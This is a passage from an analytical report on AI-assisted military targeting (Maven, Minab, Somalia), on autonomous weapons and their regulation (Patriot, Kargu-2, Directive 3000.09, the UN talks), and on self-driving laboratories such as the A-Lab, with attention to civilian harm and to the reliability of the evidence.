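The Pentagon has publicised Maven's speed more than its accuracy. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs the programme, said Maven could make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. He also said that a team of 20 using Maven and Palantir's platform had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports both claims. Foreign Policy in Focus' *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* reports that Maven supported almost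 all of 13,500 American strikes in the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

The same Airwars investigation shows why it is hard to compare these strikes with others. In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A senior technology official at Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped to find them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official had described. If the military keeps no record of which strikes relied on AI, it cannot calculate how often those strikes go wrong.

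### Barisha, 2019

One case in which Maven's role is known is the American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Three farm labourers were on their way home from an olive press about 300 metres from the raid. Helicopter fire killed two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

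Shabibi bases this account on Manson's book, which first revealed Maven's part in the raid, and on Barakat's interview with the American broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

On this account, the recognition model correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of its accuracy would have counted the detection as a success. But a vehicle detector cannot determine whether the men inside were fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi or labourers on their way home. Before Maven, the observers would have missed the vehicle and the men would probably have reached home. Better detection can therefore endanger civilians if the people using it have no better way of telling who they are looking at.

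### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a collaboration between Airwars and The Intercept published in November, uses Airwars' records to examine Maven's early effect on a whole campaign. It compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017 with those in the two years after.

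| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

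The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is weak evidence that targeting became less careful, because it rests on only about 9 strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths since 2007, while the military's official total was two. The new analysis counts at least 104 deaths in just four of those years, so the records have changed considerably since 2020.

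Even perfect counts would not show that Maven caused the increase, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump signed a directive that designated parts of Somalia areas of "active hostilities". The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that American forces could then target anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, whereas before, the person had to threaten the United States. The government also relaxed the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be hurt, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

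The earlier period includes about nine months under the looser rules, which further complicates the comparison. A better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The article acknowledges that this makes firm conclusions almost impossible.

Maven may still have contributed. It was meant to find more targets faster, so one would expect strikes to rise if it worked. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating it, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. The analysis provides no evidence that Maven made the campaign safer, but it doesn't rule that out, since the looser rules might have hidden an improvement.

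### The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that the school had once been inside the base's perimeter but was walled off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

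There is good evidence that outdated data played a central part in the strike. In March, the American military made a preliminary finding that the United States had carried out the strike because of old targeting data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which cites The New York Times. An American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site's use had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The main database still listed the site as military.

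The evidence about software is more mixed. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators considered from the start whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. That month, Semafor's sources blamed people and old information. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. Its headline overstates AI's role, because the findings list overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts.

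Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the files it used. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

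In July, CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but that people repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings only flagged a file's age and staff assumed that Maven would detect changes to a building, but the public evidence does not settle this.

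In mid-July, military leaders had still not ordered the standard intelligence review that follows such a strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By late October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. Retired general David Petraeus said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

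If these reports are right, the failure at Minab differed from a Lavender false positive because the database already listed the school as a naval base, so no model had to misidentify it. A more accurate recognition model would have helped only if someone had used it to compare the old entry with recent images. Semafor reported it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

### Do these tools reduce civilian harm?

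The Israeli military has said that the Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Palantir describes Maven as critical to protecting civilians in war. Neither statement included figures that would allow a comparison with strikes planned without the software.

Software could plausibly reduce harm to civilians, because people under fire misread maps, get tired and want revenge. B., the officer who described Lavender's lowered threshold, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) drew on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how civilians came to harm and where AI might prevent it. In one case, a pilot matched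 a threat report to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. A program that compared the pilot's aim with the reported coordinates might have caught the mistake. This research makes a good case for building such tools, but it is not evidence that Maven or the Gospel works this way.

Lawfare argues that the real fault in Minab lay in how the Pentagon selects targets, and that the military already has the tools to use AI to reduce civilian harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports sceptics' view that technology is no substitute for professional judgement.

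The effect of targeting software depends largely on whether an army uses the time it saves to check each target for longer or to attack more targets. Suppose a staff that nominates 100 targets a week, 10 of them wrongly, acquires software that halves the error rate. It would make 5 wrong nominations a week if it still nominated 100 targets, but 50 if it nominated 1,000, even though its targeting had become more accurate. RUSI concludes that Israel's use of AI in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy, and the Pentagon also emphasises speed in its claims for Maven.

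Without the software, an army might have fought more crudely and killed more people. Nobody has published the data to test this. A test would require a record of which nominations came from software, at what threshold, and what investigators found after each strike.

Tools that flag reasons not to attack seem more promising than tools that find more targets. Such a tool could compare every site on a target list with recent satellite images and hold back any that had gained a playground or a new entrance. But an army would also have to accept the delays, and CNN's sources said staff had ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence before the Minab strike.

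## Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action

An officer who uses software that nominates targets, such as Maven or Lavender, still decides whether to attack each one. With an autonomous weapon system, the last human act is to activate the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may know that it will search a certain valley for air-defence radars to attack during the next two hours, but not which radars it will attack or whether it will find any.

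Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether a person chose its particular target, not on the delay between launch and impact. A cruise missile can fly for an hour, but it is not autonomous because it flies to a building that somebody picked. If nobody chose the target, no person mediates the system's effects, so its environment is physical instead of mediated on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. A weapon with the same impact as a target-nomination system therefore scores E.4 instead of E.3.

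### What a person fixes in advance

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on these weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

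People who use an autonomous weapon can still restrict what it attacks, where and for how long. The table compares these restrictions for three kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | What a person fixes | What the weapon settles | Chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence in automatic mode | Incoming missiles, around one site, while the mode is on | Which objects are missiles and when to fire | Seconds to a minute or so |
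| Loitering munition that seeks radars | Types of radar signal, a search area, a maximum flight time | Which radar to hit, if any | None on some models |
| Drone that loses its radio link near the target | One vehicle, chosen on a screen | How to steer for the last stretch | None once the link is gone |

The Israeli Harpy, the best-known radar-seeking munition, circles over an area and dives at a radar whose signal matches a type stored in its memory. Nobody selects the individual radar, so the Harpy is autonomous under the American definition. The drone in the last row is only semi-autonomous, because its pilot chose the vehicle. But if it lost sight of that vehicle and its software picked out a similar one nearby, it would have selected a target by itself, and an outside observer might not be able to tell the difference.

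The area and duration of the search matter because the officer's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a munition attacks one type of military truck. If it searches 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes, an officer who has just watched that ground on video knows nearly as much as if he had picked the truck himself. If it searches 1,000 square kilometres for eight hours, the area multiplied by the time is 2,400 times as large. Refugees may have borrowed such a truck, or a crew may have surrendered, and the officer would not know.

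### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one by features such as speed and flight path. The system also sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply to, a technique called identification friend or foe (IFF). In automatic mode, the system can then fire unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order it to fire.

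On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the inquiry summary that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they took to be self-defence.

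The inquiry criticised how the system and its crew had been prepared. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had, and a descending jet could satisfy them. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

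A day later, an American F-16 pilot fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, after a cockpit warning that a radar had locked on. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Investigators found that the soldiers had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes the second shooting in his book *Army of None* (2018). By his account, the Patriot's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer ordered the crew to ready them, intending only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as it could. The interceptors then hit White's jet, which was in their path.

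The two shootings differ in the human role, which matters for the definition. People fired on the Tornado, acting on a machine's mistaken label. In the second case, if Scharre is right, the last human act was an order to get ready, and the officer who gave it did not realise that it amounted to permission to fire.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It judged that the system had done its main job well. Batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed kills and one probable. But identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and batteries were too isolated to check their data against other sensors. The board also criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which suited a massed missile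 attack better than the war the crews were fighting.

The board's figures explain why. In about 30 days, Iraq fired a handful of missiles at defended areas while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. The units therefore had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If *n* is the number of opportunities and *f* the chance of a mistaken attack at each one, then

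expected mistaken attacks = *nf*

With three million opportunities and an error rate of one in a million (both numbers are illustrative), the army should expect three mistaken attacks, and the chance of at least one is about 95 per cent. This is the same base-rate problem as with target lists, except that the people at risk are friendly pilots instead of civilians. Testers would need about three million independent trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent sure that a system's error rate is below one in a million.

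The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, along with better displays, software and training. That was sensible when missiles arrived one at a time. Under a heavy attack, the same change could lead to deaths, because crews that stopped to consider each track would let some missiles through. More control would not have been enough to save the Tornado's crew either, because the crew that shot it down had a choice but lacked independent information to check the label on the screen.

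### Libya and the Kargu-2

In 2021 many news outlets reported that an autonomous drone had hunted down people in Libya, perhaps for the first time. The reports came from a few sentences in a long document by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had pursued forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in 2020, and that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

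The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel had good evidence that the weapon was in Libya, in breach of the embargo, but it did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or attribute a particular death to the weapon. The panel's remark about programming describes what the weapon could do but does not establish which mode its users had selected. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator's command, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

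Wreckage is unlikely to show whether a drone found its target on its own, because a drone steered by a pilot may leave the same fragments. Only recorded flight data would distinguish the two cases. The Libyan case is therefore plausibly the first use of an autonomous weapon against people, but this has not been proven.

### Drones in Ukraine

Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Most of these drones have little autonomy. When a pilot flies the drone using its camera, a mission typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Russia launched about 5,300 long-range Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile,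 but a basic Shahed only flies to coordinates that somebody entered before launch.

Armies want more autonomous drones because jamming, hills and distance can all cut the radio link to the operator, and the drone then usually crashes or drifts off course. Both armies in Ukraine have therefore adopted software that holds a course or keeps a target in view. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine there.

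In an earlier CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar, one of the paper's two authors, put the success rate of drone attacks at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and around 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. If those figures are representative, one or two drones can do the work of several. The figures measure how often a drone reaches its target, not how often the target was the right one. Autonomous navigation also makes a drone more likely to hit a farmer's van if that is what the pilot has aimed it at.

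It is harder to establish whether any drone in Ukraine chooses its own targets. The 2026 paper is inconsistent. It dismisses "marketing noise" and says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Later it says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from each engagement. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The agency belongs to one side in the war, but it had examined captured V2Us. The most cautious conclusion is that Russia has used a drone built to pick targets alone, while nobody outside its army knows how often the drone does so or how accurately.

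Few of the hundreds of thousands of drones used in the war each month choose their own targets. That could change quickly, because a drone that already recognises vehicles and steers itself needs no new hardware to attack without a pilot choosing the target.

### The American directive

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the United States does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports have often said it does. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal ones. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 government paper, what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.

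Judgement in this sense is a much looser requirement than control. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not have to approve each shot. An officer who sends a radar-seeking munition over a valley could meet the standard without learning what it hit. This flexibility lets one policy cover both a ship's defences and a small drone, but it also means no outsider could show that a given level of judgement was too low.

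Other parts of the directive are more definite. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Operators must have clear ways to switch functions on and off. The military must test weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test them again after significant software changes.

Most new autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before the weapon enters service, a second round of approval is required, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process for urgent military need, and Congress now requires notice of every waiver.

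One exemption from this review covers defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and their intended targets are objects, not people. A Patriot battery that guards a base against missiles fits this description closely. The exemption depends on the intended target, and the Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were meant to hit missiles. Exempt systems must still pass testing and legal review, but a weapon of this type would not automatically go before the senior panel.

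The 2023 directive replaced a 2012 version. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews but imposed no major new limits on development. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security wrote that summer that the term "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning and that the update could tighten the definitions. It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

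CSIS wants the new definition to cover command software as well as drones and munitions. If a program assigns targets to a hundred drones that only follow its orders, the program makes the lethal decision. The existing directive partly covers this case. It defines an operator as a person, so a drone whose target came from a program alone cannot count as semi-autonomous. But the directive also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, and an official could classify the command software that way and skip its review. A rule explicitly covering command software would prevent this.

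### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

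The UN arms conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that delegates instead gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

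Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday evening the talks had moved behind closed doors and the majority was making concessions. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "prohibitions" had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold supports a treaty and calls the result a veto for Russia and the United States over future binding rules in this forum.

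The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". It commits governments to drafting a text, which ten years of discussion had not achieved, but Russia and the United States can still refuse to make that text binding in 2028. Stop Killer Robots reports the support of 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST more cautiously describes those states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

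Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use by stigmatising them, but at first it would bind mainly countries already willing to accept limits.

### A ban, limits or existing law

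About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. They argue that it is immoral to let a machine determine whether a particular person dies, because it does not understand what a life is worth. They also doubt that software can apply the law of war, which requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. Both judgments depend on context, as does recognising surrender, because a soldier who is surrendering may look much like one who is taking aim.

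The best argument against a ban is that a weapon with a human operator can be worse for civilians than an autonomous one. The US government argued in 2018 that automatic identification and tracking could let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less harm to bystanders. A drone that cannot operate autonomously may fall on whatever is below if it loses its link to the operator. A total ban would also outlaw missile defences in automatic mode, which protect people when there is no time for human approval. This is a strong case against banning every autonomous weapon, but a much weaker one for allowing weapons that seek out people. Missile defences can learn a good deal about what a missile is from its speed and path, but a person's shape reveals very little about whether he is a lawful target.

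The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, takes a middle position. Since 2021 it has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. These limits would allow missile defence and would keep the conditions a weapon encounters close to those its user knew about at launch. In an August working paper, ICRC (2026) set out the elements it considers critical for a treaty.

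The Patriot shows how such limits can fail. It had a narrow set of intended targets, guarded a fixed area and was supervised by people, yet it killed three friendly airmen. A limit on target type works only if the software classifies targets correctly. Limits on area and time are more robust, because a weapon can stay within them without recognising anything, and they reduce *n* in the earlier formula whatever the error rate is. Armies object that tight limits would restrict them most where they most want autonomy, on long flights over ground that they can neither watch nor reach by radio.

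Russia argues that states can rely on existing law because it already applies to every weapon. An attack on civilians is unlawful whether a soldier or a program picked them, and states that have joined the relevant treaty must review new weapons for legality. Russia also argues that new rules could become outdated quickly, or weaken the existing ones by implying that they left a gap. The majority at Geneva replied that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting in mind. The law requires commanders to take care in choosing targets, but it doesn't specify how much they must know about a target that a weapon will choose six hours later.

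American policy lends some support to the majority. The Pentagon wrote rules on time, area and testing into the directive, evidently because it thought its forces needed more than the general law. Its reluctance to accept similar rules in a treaty may have more to do with the difficulty of checking whether rivals comply. Inspectors can count missiles, but a limit on search area may be a software setting that an army could change once they left.

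## How self-driving laboratories choose and run experiments

A chemist who starts a self-driving laboratory sets the limits of a search and lets software make the individual choices, much as an officer does with an autonomous weapon. A wrong choice in the laboratory usually does far less harm than one by a weapon, often wasting no more than a few grams of powder. But the software uses each result to make later choices, so one mistake can affect a whole series of experiments.

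### One turn of the cycle

A self-driving laboratory might look for the mixture of ingredients with the highest yield. In the process described in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), software keeps a model of what is known so far, selects an experiment and translates it into instructions for the machines. Robots carry out the experiment, instruments collect the data, and the software updates its model and selects the next experiment.

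The model usually gives two numbers for every untried mixture, a predicted yield μ and an uncertainty σ. The uncertainty is small for mixtures close to ones the laboratory has already tested and larger for unfamiliar ones. Choosing experiments from such predictions is known as Bayesian optimisation. It needs a rule for comparing a safe bet with a long shot, and a common one is expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, *f**, if any result below *f** counts as zero:

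(μ − *f**)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *f**)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The term with μ − *f** favours mixtures with high predictions, and the term with σ favours mixtures with uncertain predictions.

If the best yield so far is 0.80, two candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate | μ | σ | Chance of beating 0.80 | Expected improvement |
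|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative of the best mixture | 0.82 | 0.02 | 84% | 0.022 |
| Little-known mixture | 0.75 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.038 |

For the close relative, *z* is 1 and the score is 0.02 × 0.841 + 0.02 × 0.242, or about 0.022. For the little-known mixture, *z* is −⅓ and the score is −0.05 × 0.369 + 0.15 × 0.377, or about 0.038. The laboratory therefore runs the little-known mixture, even though that mixture will probably fall short of the record. If it beats the record, it will do so by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.026 for the close relative.

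Suppose the little-known mixture yields 0.70, measured with an instrument that is typically off by 0.03. The model's prediction for it drops to 0.70 and the uncertainty shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03, leaving almost no expected improvement. Predictions for similar mixtures drop too. The close relative now has the higher score, so the laboratory tries it next.

### Adam and the mobile chemist

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) traces the first published self-driving laboratory for improving chemical reactions to 1988. That laboratory had a robotic arm and an instrument that measured how much light a sample absorbed, and it raised yields by changing the reaction time or the amount of one reagent.

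The robot scientist Adam tested hypotheses instead of maximising a yield. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes to propose candidate genes, then tested them by growing yeast, as *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* explains. It could start about 1,000 new experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. In 2009 its makers reported that Adam had generated and tested its own hypotheses about these genes, and that they had confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments.

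The University of Liverpool's mobile chemist, described in *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), was a robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory and operated its instruments. It used Bayesian optimisation to search for mixtures that produce more hydrogen from water under light, varying ten ingredients and conditions. The additives included dyes, salts and surfactants (soap-like substances). The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with.

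Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* reports that the robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours and chose from more than 98 million possible experiments, so it tried about one in 142,000. This shows how many experiments a good selection rule can save. But the sixfold gain is measured from the robot's starting point, so it does not show how close the robot came to the best possible mixture, or how a chemist would have done in the same eight days.

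### The A-Lab

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab works. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, bakes mixtures of powders to produce inorganic compounds that calculations predict to be stable. It then has to work out what it has made, which is harder than the mobile chemist's task of measuring a quantity of gas.

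Researchers give the A-Lab a list of target compounds. For each one, a model trained on 33,343 published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with similar known materials, and another model proposes a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, bake them for four hours, grind up the product and measure it with X-rays. If none of these recipes produces a sample that is more than half target compound, an active-learning program proposes new ones. It works out which pairs of substances reacted along the way, then looks for ingredients that avoid the unhelpful reactions and leave the most energy for the final step, rather than choosing recipes by expected improvement. For one calcium iron phosphate, this raised the yield by about 70 per cent.

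The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2023, and its authors later corrected it.

| | As first published | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attempted in 17 days | 58 | 57 |
| Successes | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, and 30 per cent of them produced their target material. Of the 36 materials still counted as successes, 30 were made with recipes based on chemists' published work. The active-learning program supplied the recipes for the other six.

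**Reading the X-ray patterns.** X-rays scatter from a crystalline powder most strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. A neural network compared each measured pattern with simulated patterns for known compounds and for the target. It did this 100 times, with a random half of its connections switched off each time, and the most frequent answer was chosen. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, then carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal to minimize the mismatch between its calculated pattern and the measured one. A small mismatch shows that a structure could explain the pattern, but a different structure might explain it equally well.

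### Were the materials new?

A group of chemists at Princeton and University College London went through the claimed products and concluded that none of them was new. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found at least one fault in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products that the original paper had classed as full successes. (These are not the same 36 that remained after the correction.)

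| Fault | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fitted model clearly failed to match the pattern | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common fault is predicting an ordered arrangement of atoms for a material that is probably disordered. One target contained both tin and antimony, and the prediction gave each metal its own set of positions in the crystal. In real crystals, such metals often share the same positions at random, and chemists had reported this disordered version decades earlier. The database that supplied the targets contains only ordered structures, so the ordered version looked new. X-ray measurements could hardly distinguish the two versions, because X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin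 atom has 50 while an antimony atom has 51. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had probably made the known disordered compound.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published images, and they do not claim their own fits are definitive. Their main argument does not require definitive fits, because a pattern is not evidence of a new compound if a known one explains it equally well.

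In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team concede the point about novelty, explaining that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, but X-rays alone could not settle the other four. Independent reviewers checked this reanalysis. The team also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected article counts a disordered version of a target as a success and notes that other chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

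The A-Lab's results are still good evidence that it can often make a compound whose recipe was not in its training data. That is useful, but it is a much smaller claim than the discovery of 41 materials. Even by the team's own count, the automated analysis overstated the certainty of one success in ten.

### When the loop acts on a wrong reading

If a chemist misreads a pattern, the next experiment may well expose the mistake. In a closed loop, the software uses the misreading to choose the next experiment. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-written by several of the A-Lab's creators, warns that wrong readings may cause more trouble for decision-making algorithms than for human experts.

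In the earlier example, suppose the little-known mixture really yields 0.70, but a faulty instrument reports 0.95. The close relative, with its prediction of 0.82 and uncertainty of 0.02, now has almost no chance of beating the best recorded result. The software drops what may be the best real candidate and tests mixtures that resemble the false success. Their poor results will gradually lower the predictions for similar mixtures, but while 0.95 stays on record, real improvements will look like failures. A false low reading does damage that is harder to notice, because the software lowers its prediction for the mixture and may never test it again, just as the simulated trading agents gave up on large orders after some bad luck.

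The A-Lab's design adds two risks. It stops working on a target once it records a success, so it never retests the target if that success was false. It also keeps a database of the reactions it has observed, and skips recipes predicted to lead to the same intermediate products as those already tried. This can rule out up to 80 per cent of the possible recipes for a target, so if the lab misidentifies an intermediate, it could skip good recipes without testing them.

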